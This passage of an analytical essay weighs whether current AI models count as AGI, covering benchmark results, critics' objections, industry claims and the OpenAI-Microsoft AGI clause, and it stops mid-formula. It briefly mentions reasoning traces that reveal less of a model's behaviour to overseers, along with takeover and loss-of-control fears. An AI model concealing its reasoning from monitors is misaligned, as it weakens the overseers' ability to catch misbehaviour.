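The main result for the lowest tier comes from an experiment that two other San Diego researchers, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reported in March 2025. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then chose which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have picked it about half the time, so these judges evidently relied on cues that the model produced more convincingly than real people did. The result also depended on instructing the model to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, judges picked GPT-4.5 only 36% of the time.

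Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add an older example of a chatbot easily fooling judges, Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy. Such examples are a good reason to give the 73% little weight, but the case in *Nature* depends much more on the expert tier.

The expert tier has a different weakness, because its achievements come from several systems. The 73% came from GPT-4.5. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, one contributor credits an enhanced version of Google's Gemini with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another contributor doubts that "an LLM" is one definite thing that could be intelligent, since the line between two versions, or between two conversations with the same version, may be little more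 than branding. That goes too far, because developers can run a specified model and record what it does. But for some existing system to be AGI, that one system has to do everything the tier requires. This was a bigger problem in February than it is now that Astra has done well across mathematics, coding and unfamiliar games.

Depth is also harder to establish than breadth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models pass many tests researchers associate with sophisticated human thought, but small changes to a test can cause them to make mistakes, and their actions sometimes don't match their stated knowledge.

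### Memorised text, world models, bodies and agency

Chen and colleagues reply to ten objections. Perhaps the best known is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training text and so must fail on new problems. They answer that current models do solve new problems, including unpublished mathematical ones, and that people who demand a discovery on the scale of relativity are asking for more than almost any human achieves.

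In the Leiter Reports discussion, one critic restates the objection as the claim that models can interpolate but not extrapolate. On this view, a model can write a Beatles song in the style of Webern, which falls between examples it has seen, but can't go beyond them to write "Eleanor Rigby". Another contributor replies that this distinction is hard to apply because the examples have so many dimensions that almost any new input lies outside the region they cover. Nearly everything a model does with new input would then count as extrapolation.

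Mathematics seems to be a better test, because someone can check whether a result is new. The contributors' evidence was mixed. They quoted a paper on problems that Paul Erdős left open, which found that several AI solutions announced as new were already in the literature, and that the right expert could easily have found the others. Since then, Astra has solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is much harder to explain as copying. The claim that models only repeat their training text now looks untenable. It is still possible that they recombine known techniques very well but rarely invent new ones, though this may also be true of most mathematicians.

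A second objection is that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that standard, a system that predicts a glass will probably break if it falls on tile, but not on a cushion, has at least a small world model. Ali Hasan, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that this conflicts with John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His answers convince people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. If Searle is right, correct answers about the glass don't show that the system understands anything.

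The philosopher Edward Feser accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they need to prove. The charge fits the reply about world models well, because that reply defines a world model by the answers a system gives, and the critics deny that good answers are enough. Anyone who already thinks of understanding as an ability will accept the definition, but it gives Searle's followers no reason to change their minds. They would also be assuming what they need to prove if they simply insisted that understanding takes more than ability.

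The third objection is that intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, replies that Hawking still had a body, and that the usual argument is about feedback from an environment rather than the human body as such. Daniel Story's criticism is more serious. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of AGI as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and some of those tasks, such as controlling one's movements, involve a body. Story argues that they can't use human tasks as the standard and then dismiss some of them as anthropocentric.

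The radio example seems to show that a mind can be intelligent without moving. But to keep their definition, Chen and colleagues have to limit "cognitive tasks" to those a system can do through text, images or a computer. Their claim is still large, but it covers desk-based work and falls well short of Mark Gubrud's 1997 standard, which requires a system to be able to fill almost any role in industry or war.

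The fourth objection is that models lack agency because they don't form their own goals. Chen and colleagues concede that models generally act only when given a task, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which they see as a system that answers accurately when asked. A critic at Leiter Reports replies that a general intelligence has to cope with open-ended situations where nobody has specified the goal, so it must be able to work out what is worth doing. If a model can't do that, the critic argues, the general intelligence belongs to the user who chooses the task.

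Agents already choose many intermediate goals. An agent that has to repair a program may decide to write a test, run it, and return to an earlier plan when the test fails. Agents usually don't choose the final goal, and another contributor suggests this is partly a product decision, since companies don't want unpredictable goals in a deployed system. An employee who carries out a difficult assignment is using general intelligence even though the employer chose the assignment. So general intelligence doesn't seem to require final goals of one's own. Skill at handling vague assignments does seem necessary, and the comparison with an oracle doesn't show that models have it.

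### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

The fourth step is the most contested. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the discussion at Daily Nous that behaviour can't define intelligence, because a large enough look-up table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. For every possible conversation, the table would contain a good next reply that somebody had written in advance.

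Nobody could build such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this but says the example only has to show that good output and intelligence are different things, which it does. But he then cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

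Maudlin's argument about evidence is better. A glance is usually enough to recognise real fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have spent years making convincing imitations and that the store might stock them. Similarly, good answers from an unassisted person are strong evidence of intelligence, but the same answers are weaker evidence when they come from a machine that engineers trained on human writing. Maudlin says this isn't bias against machines, because an inference to the best explanation should take account of everything we know.

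Bayes' theorem makes the point more precise. Let G be the claim that a system has general intelligence, and B its observed behaviour:

$$\frac{P(G\mid B)}{P(\neg G\mid B)}=\frac{P(B\mid G)}{P(B\mid\neg G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

The left side is the odds that the system is generally intelligent after we see what it does. The last fraction is the odds beforehand, and the middle fraction measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start even and a generally intelligent system would pass a certain exam 90% of the time. If a system without general intelligence would pass only 1% of the time, a pass raises the odds to 90 to 1. But if training on similar exams would let a system without general intelligence pass 60% of the time, a pass raises the odds to only 1.5 to 1.

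As Maudlin says, the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. Behaviour can still be evidence about machines, but the tests should be ones that a system without general intelligence would probably fail despite its training. Chen and colleagues are right that nobody needs to look inside the system first, provided the tests are good enough.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that outputs are enough to judge whether a system is intelligent. In an experiment they describe, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. They conclude that very different processes can produce similar outputs. That is true, but the researchers detected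 the difference by observing how the models responded to uncertainty, which is also behaviour. The experiment is therefore a better argument for more thorough tests than for giving up on behavioural evidence.

Inferring thought from a model's behavior may also be circular. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers design language models to produce the outward signs of thought, so those signs aren't independent evidence of it. This objection applies strongly to friendly conversation but much less to programming. As Salvaggio admits, code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

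### How much of the argument survives

General intelligence can't require perfection, because then no person would have it. But this excuses only failures that are normal in people. Chen and colleagues compare the false statements of language models to human false memories, and one commenter at Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where their own knowledge ends. It is normal for an intelligent adult not to know organic chemistry, but not to forget every conversation as soon as it ends. David Duffy replies in the same discussion that people with severe memory disorders can still be generally intelligent. That seems right, but such a person would struggle in most jobs, so the example supports a claim about intelligence more than a claim about the ability to do most human tasks.

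Using humans as the standard is reasonable too, but it doesn't settle the question as fully as Chen and colleagues suggest. *Turing cycles*, a reply on a philosophy blog, calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities". If that is right, the answer to the title question is yes for some abilities and no for others. Chen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they deny that there is an exact threshold. But even with an inexact threshold, a system that far exceeds people in some abilities and falls far below them in others is not a clear case either way, so their subtitle, "The evidence is clear", is too strong.

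The claim about breadth has held up best, and later models have strengthened it. The claim about depth is true of many tasks but unproven for "almost all" of them. The inference from behaviour is sound if general intelligence is defined by what a system can do. It doesn't persuade anyone who defines general intelligence by how the system does those things or whether it understands them.

This makes the conclusion defensible on a modest definition, such as Emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's ladder. The conclusion doesn't follow if AGI requires every skill a human can acquire, or better performance than people at most paid work. *Turing cycles* also objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which invites the common confusion between AGI and superintelligence, though they use the term carefully.

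### What the industry's declarations assert

Company leaders have made several statements about AGI that sound alike but make different claims. Greg Brockman's remarks about Astra were partly a prediction. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as expecting people to look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no such formal claim in its launch materials. In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described AGI as something that text models were going to reach.

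Jensen Huang hedged less in September. Neither man named a test for AGI then, but Huang had accepted one in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed defining AGI as AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and Huang said he thought this was already possible. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. Huang said an AI agent might build an app that briefly became a huge hit before the company went out of business, but that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

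That criterion is much weaker than it sounds, because if enough agents release apps, one might succeed by luck. One success would be little evidence that a typical agent can manage staff, deal with a lawsuit or keep a product going for ten years. People can at least check a billion-dollar valuation, but Huang was talking about what an agent might do, not reporting that one had done it.

Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, said in January 2026 that agents able to work on long tasks were "functionally AGI". Its partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang defined AGI as the ability to figure things out, which they said requires knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. Their main example was an agent that found a suitable candidate for a job in about half an hour. Their definition doesn't specify how many things a system must figure out, or how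 often it must succeed. By "functionally", they meant that usefulness mattered more to them than a technical definition. That may be reasonable for investors, but many useful systems aren't general.

According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, made the more limited suggestion that some current models had reached a kind of AGI, and said that Claude's coding was comparable to that of Anthropic's top engineers. A company could test that comparison fairly directly, but even if it held, it would show expert ability in only one occupation.

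Sam Altman and Elon Musk have spoken of a singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI drives change too quickly for people to predict or control. In June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity". These are claims about the speed and direction of change, and neither man named a measurement that would disprove them. They also don't imply that AGI exists, since AI could already be speeding up AI research while lacking many ordinary abilities. Altman still denied that OpenAI had AGI more than a year after he announced the takeoff, and he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

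Of these declarations, only Huang's in March came with a test that a system could clearly pass or fail, and the interviewer proposed the test.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Under the AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, a declaration of AGI would have left Microsoft with rights to OpenAI's older models but not to the AGI system itself. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to insist on a demanding definition.

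The two companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. From then on, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. But verification would still end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods if they hadn't already expired in 2030. The companies didn't say in the announcement which definition of AGI the panel would use.

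In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the remaining contractual consequences of reaching AGI. OpenAI's revenue payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Brockman's claim about Astra could still help sell the product or attract investors, but no panel has to decide whether he was right.

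## The case that current models are not general

People who deny that current models are general disagree about what the models lack. Yann LeCun says they don't understand the physical world. Gary Marcus says they reason unreliably when a problem departs from their training data, and François Chollet has long argued that high scores reflect huge amounts of training rather than general ability. Others, including some who build frontier models, say that models don't learn from the work they do. Evidence against one of these objections may not weaken the others.

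### Predicting the physical world

LeCun runs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of the world that includes the effects of the system's own actions. Language models instead learn to predict text, and people rarely write down physical details such as how a full cup behaves when somebody bumps the table.

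His alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA system turns its input into a compact internal description and learns to predict the description of what comes next. Because the system doesn't have to predict every word or pixel, its descriptions can leave out the exact motion of leaves in the wind and keep whether the car ahead is braking.

LeCun supports his view by comparing the amount of data that language models and children take in, as Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* explains. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if vision delivers two megabytes per second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes. Yet LeCun estimates, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, that a person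 reading twelve hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the training text of a somewhat larger model.

One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so a byte from the eye carries much less new information than a byte of text, which weakens the comparison. Children born blind miss nearly all of this visual data and still grow up generally intelligent. Text plausibly still leaves out a lot about the physical world, but a model might learn the missing information from images or infer it.

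Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can predict the consequences of actions in at least some settings. ARC Prize reports that in a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra, which had access to a code interpreter, wrote one program to model the patrols and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. This is a world model in the ordinary sense, but it covers only a small grid with fixed rules.

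Robots are a more direct test. LeCun said in Seoul on October 12 that robots need an entirely new kind of AI to perform actions nobody has trained them for, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. About four weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's claim that the model controls physical robots much better than its predecessors, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. Anthropic's video shows the model using robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat most of the AI systems built specifically for robots.

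These are a company's claims about its own product, and success in simulation doesn't show that a robot can handle real objects safely. Still, if predicting text were as poor a foundation as LeCun says, it's hard to see why a language model would beat most of the specialists. He could reasonably answer that a household robot must be far more reliable than a demonstration video can show.

### Errors that compound

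LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which he has made since about 2023. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. Suppose each step has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. The chance of getting through n steps is then

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would still usually fail at long tasks. It would complete 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

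The formula assumes that no mistake can be undone, whereas an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, see the error message and fix the fault. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, the formula becomes

$$P=\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

Repairing 90% of mistakes raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to about 90%, but at 1,000 steps the chance is back to 37%. Correction therefore lets the agent complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls as tasks get longer. A model may also overlook a mistake because of the same misunderstanding that caused it, in which case the share of mistakes it repairs is lowest where repair is most needed.

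Measured progress on long tasks shows that the error rate can fall. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* cites METR's finding that the latest models in mid-2026 could finish jobs that take an engineer more than a working day, compared with less than an hour at the start of 2025. If failures arrived at a constant rate, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would have a 1.1% chance of failure for each minute of human work. For a model that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, the chance would be about 0.14%, an eightfold drop in less than two years.

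The failures don't seem to arrive at a constant rate either. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons, given earlier, were 70 minutes at 80% success and 12 hours at 50%. If failures arrived at a constant rate, the 70-minute figure would imply a 50% horizon of only about 3.6 hours. The measured horizon could be longer because the model repairs many of its mistakes, or because some long tasks are easy for it and others nearly impossible.

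Progress on real work may be slower than tests suggest. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests such as METR's favour tidy tasks, because a computer must be able to judge success or failure. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal tasks, which show that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR has also become more cautious about measurement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

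The argument about correction predicts a gap between tidy and messy work, because a failed software test shows an agent that it has made a mistake, while a badly chosen research question may go unnoticed for weeks. So LeCun has identified a real problem with long tasks, but nobody has shown that it puts a fixed limit on what agents can do.

### Reasoning outside the training data

Marcus has made his main complaint since 1998, when he described training small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he then gave a network an odd number such as 1111, it answered 1110, because it had never seen a final 1 and had learned to put a 0 there. A person who saw the same examples would probably have inferred the rule "copy the input".

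Marcus thinks modern models have a version of the same weakness. In an October 2025 lecture, which R&D World covered, he said they often fail when a task differs from what they trained on. His examples included image generators that couldn't label the parts of an elephant or drew five hands when someone asked for three. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic components, which store explicit rules and apply them to any input.

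An experiment by researchers at Apple in June 2025 seemed to support him. They gave language models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A simulator checked every move. Models that reason at length before answering did better than ordinary models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on large puzzles. Near the point where they failed, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure barely helped.

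Critics found three problems with the study. First, models had to write out every move. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves for n disks, so ten disks require 1,023. By LeCun's formula, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would finish 36% of the time. Fifteen disks require 32,767 moves, which could exceed the models' maximum answer length. Second, the researchers included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted the models' answers as failures. Third, models could write a short program that prints the moves for large towers when critics asked for one.

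The experiment showed that models of that generation executed long procedures unreliably without tools, even when given the procedure. They may still have understood the puzzle, since many people who understand it perfectly would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the model impressive and said it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built symbolic descriptions of the games on ARC-AGI-3. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks.

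OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra produces those descriptions, so it's unclear whether Astra shows he was right. If engineers built in a symbolic component, he was right about the remedy. If an ordinary neural network learned to write useful symbols because this helped it win, he was right that symbols matter but wrong to think engineers had to add them.

### Learning on the spot

On a podcast in 2024, when language models scored poorly on his puzzle benchmark, Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI. He said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years because money had moved away from other approaches. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeats this view and adds that no language model has come close to succeeding on the benchmark, a claim that Astra's results have made outdated.

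They also refuted a prediction by Chollet's own foundation, ARC Prize, which expected before it released ARC-AGI-3 that even a model that solved a game would need many more actions than a person. With the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. ARC Prize now calls the pattern almost binary, because once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

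This is the best experimental evidence against the claim that models can't learn on the spot, but it is weaker evidence about their total efficiency. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and spent more than $17,000 on Astra's run. Chollet can still argue that the models needed a great deal of training to gain this ability, but it is now harder to argue that training gave them only the answers.

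### Always the first day at the job

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, extremely well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports. Such a recruit lacks continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after training ends.

Some people inside the industry agree. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems in April 2026. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, after saying in December 2025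 that it could be five to ten years away. He seems to think the gaps are real but that researchers will soon close them.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related tasks in fields such as software engineering, database querying and demand forecasting. It measured how much each agent improved with experience, separately from its initial ability. Agents often gave too much weight to what they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Special memory systems didn't fix this, and they worked less well than leaving the record of earlier tasks in the model's prompt.

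The second experiment, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), resembles a series of assignments for a new employee. More than 50 specialists wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, covering 89 professional roles. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and later levels build on experience from earlier ones. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

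An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 46% of the levels and finish about 24% of the tasks, which is very close to the best result. The totals are therefore not evidence that the agent with that result improved as it went along. It may still have improved, because the later levels may be harder and learning may have offset the added difficulty. Measuring how far the agents fall short of people would also require knowing how new employees do on the same ladders.

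In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), an agent does AI research on a fixed budget, forming hypotheses, running code and choosing a final solution. The paper measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores and how good its final solution is. An agent that starts each project afresh can still do useful research, but a human has to supply the lessons from earlier ones.

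A common reply is that notes and long prompts can substitute for learning, and they often do. The success of plain prompts in the first experiment suggests that this substitute can improve without a new architecture. Companies also release new models every few months, each trained on more recent data, but a new release doesn't include what one customer's agent recently discovered. Of the four complaints, the one about learning had held up best by late 2026.

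### Jagged AGI

Jaggedness means performing at an expert level on some tasks while failing at others that people find easy. Specialists expected to find plenty of it in Astra. Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that there were trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

Independent tests found weaknesses of a less childish kind. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Astra also did worse on customer service, scientific programming and reasoning across long documents. Its hallucination rate on the firm's test fell from Sol's 92% to 51%. (That rate counts only questions the model doesn't get right, so it doesn't mean that half of all answers are false.)

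Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, tried Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. He judged it against a limited definition of AGI, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He concluded that the model "almost" met this definition and called it "Jagged AGI".

Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lighted keys into a game console. Fable worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. He then asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. Fable compared 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about upcoming building projects. It estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick thought the plan was as good as an MBA team's,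 but he stopped before the business launched, so he didn't learn whether Fable could run it.

Fable's failures were mostly errors of judgment. When he asked for an enjoyable version of a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first attempt was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. It also wrote an original research paper estimating that new company registrations in Colorado rose about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with more analysis and never cut anything.

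Mollick had early access to the model, chose the tasks and judged the results himself, so this is a demonstration rather than a controlled test. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found it convincing and recommended it especially to skeptics, though he couldn't afford to repeat the trials. The trials suggest that the remaining gaps are no longer simple mistakes but failures to judge what is worth doing and when to stop. These failures are harder to test for and may matter more in a job.

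AI's abilities had become very uneven, as mathematics and writing show. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from late November, says that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so specialists mainly need to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis. The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

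### The skeptics' record

Skeptics have made enough dated predictions to allow a rough count of how many were right. The table leaves out Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, which is still open. In early September, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the bet's ten tasks.

| Date | Prediction | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | LeCun: no model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed by 2023 |
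| 2022 | Marcus: scaling won't solve the core problems | Mixed |
| April 2024 | Marcus: AI won't be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Held |
| Before August 2025 | Marcus: GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Held at launch |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: AGI is about a decade away | Open |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize: people will stay more efficient in unfamiliar games | Failed in September 2026 |
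| June 2026 | LeCun: AI companies face a "big bubble explosion" unless they raise prices | Open |
| September 2026 | Marcus: AI won't do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 | Open |

Marcus made the 2024 and September 2026 predictions in response to Elon Musk. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars both times and got no reply. His prediction about scaling has a mixed record because models have improved greatly since 2022 but still invent facts. Developers also added new training methods and tools, so nobody knows what larger models alone would have achieved.

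*Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports LeCun's warning about prices. Since then, prices have moved in both directions. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, compared with $4 for Sol, while Anthropic made Fable 5.2 cheaper than the previous version.

The predictions that held were that progress would be slower than an optimist had forecast or that a product would fall short of its publicity, while those that clearly failed were that models would be unable to do some particular thing. This record is a good reason to doubt confident dates for AGI, but also a reason to doubt that any particular ability is permanently out of reach. Being right about 2025 is weak evidence of being right about 2030, especially when the opposing forecast was Musk's, since his forecasts are easy to beat.

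### Whether AI needs new architectures

The four complaints lead to different research programmes. LeCun wants to replace language models with systems built around a world model. Marcus wants hybrids, and doubts that a single general system is the right goal for now. His favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which is highly specialised. Richard Sutton, who argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that methods relying on more computing power work best in the long run, now also agrees with Marcus that language models have serious limits.

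Greg Brockman of OpenAI disagreed in the spring of 2026. He estimated that the company was 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. He expected one kind of model to handle speech, images and text, and its weakest abilities to improve until it could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Hassabis takes a position between them. He thinks important pieces are missing but expects them within about three years.

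In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three quarters of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates Astra and Fable, and the meaning of "current approaches" has since changed, because developers now combine language models with long reinforcement training, code interpreters and memory tools. If such a combination eventually learns on the job, Brockman will call it the same architecture and Marcus will call it a hybrid, and both may be partly right.

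People on each side have a financial reason to be confident. LeCun was raising $1 billion for his alternative when he warned of the bubble, and OpenAI needs investors to believe that its current approach leads to AGI. Their arguments may still be sound, but experiments such as the continual-learning tests are better evidence than either side's confidence.

### Why Marcus and LeCun disagree about policy

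Marcus and LeCun both deny that AGI exists, but they want different things from governments. The day after Astra's release, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), Marcus wrote, "What I am freaked about is not imminent AGI." He was worried about OpenAI, which he considers too irresponsible to manage its own technology. One of his reasons was that Astra's written reasoning reveals less of what the model is doing, which weakens one of the few tools developers have for catching misbehaviour. He still thought ordinary security practices could probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

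By October 5 Marcus was calling for more regulation generally. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that he thinks AI will cause deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework is enough. This is consistent with his doubts about AGI, because an unreliable system can do serious harm if people connect it to something important.

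LeCun opposes slowing development. In Paris he attributed the warnings of Dario Amodei and others partly to a wish to appear ethical and to "an enormous superiority complex". Those motives, even if real, wouldn't make the warnings false. In Seoul he gave better reasons. He said that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, that developers can adjust language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that AI advances gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system won't suddenly appear. He also said that outside mathematics and software, today's AI mostly replays what people already know. Those are large exceptions, because AI systems use software to break into other companies, and researchers use it to build the next model.

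LeCun's argument is stronger against fears of a sudden takeover than against Marcus's worry about accidents. LeCun said in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. But aviation has those standards because regulators can ground unsafe aircraft, and Marcus complains that nobody has comparable power over AI companies.

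## The view that crossing an AGI threshold would change little

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor decline to say whether AGI has arrived, because they don't think much depends on the answer. They made their case in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, when people were arguing about whether OpenAI's o3 model was AGI. They thought it wasn't crazy to call o3 AGI, but that this revealed more about the term than about the model.

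To show why, they imagined a far more competent system with the same design. Language models play chess badly, but this system would be superhuman at it because it would download a chess engine. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real-world tasks. If a company announced that it was AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include technologies as powerful as electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They deny only that AI's effects will arrive suddenly once it reaches some level of ability.

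### Why AGI is unlike the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will lack the two properties that made a working bomb a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb quickly affected the war and then the world order. In their view, no level of AI capability has special significance, and a new model has little effect on the economy until people find ways to use it.

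The first claim is convincing, given how hard it is to say which definitions GPT-6 Astra meets. But a change without a clear threshold can still be large and fast. No particular day separates childhood from adulthood, yet adults can do far more damage than children. AI could likewise transform the world within three years without anyone being able to name the day it became AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) takes roughly this view of the dangers, expecting risks such as weapons proliferation and loss of control to emerge as systems gain reasoning ability and autonomy, rather than at a single milestone. So the argument depends mostly on the second claim, that the effects will be slow.

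### How quickly AI spreads through the economy

Before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to turn it into products, customers have to reorganise their work around those products, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for so long. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in about seven at 10%, a rate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider possible but doubtful.

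They expect the slowest parts of the economy to hold back the rest. A standard formula from computing shows how strong this effect can be. If AI makes a share a of a process k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

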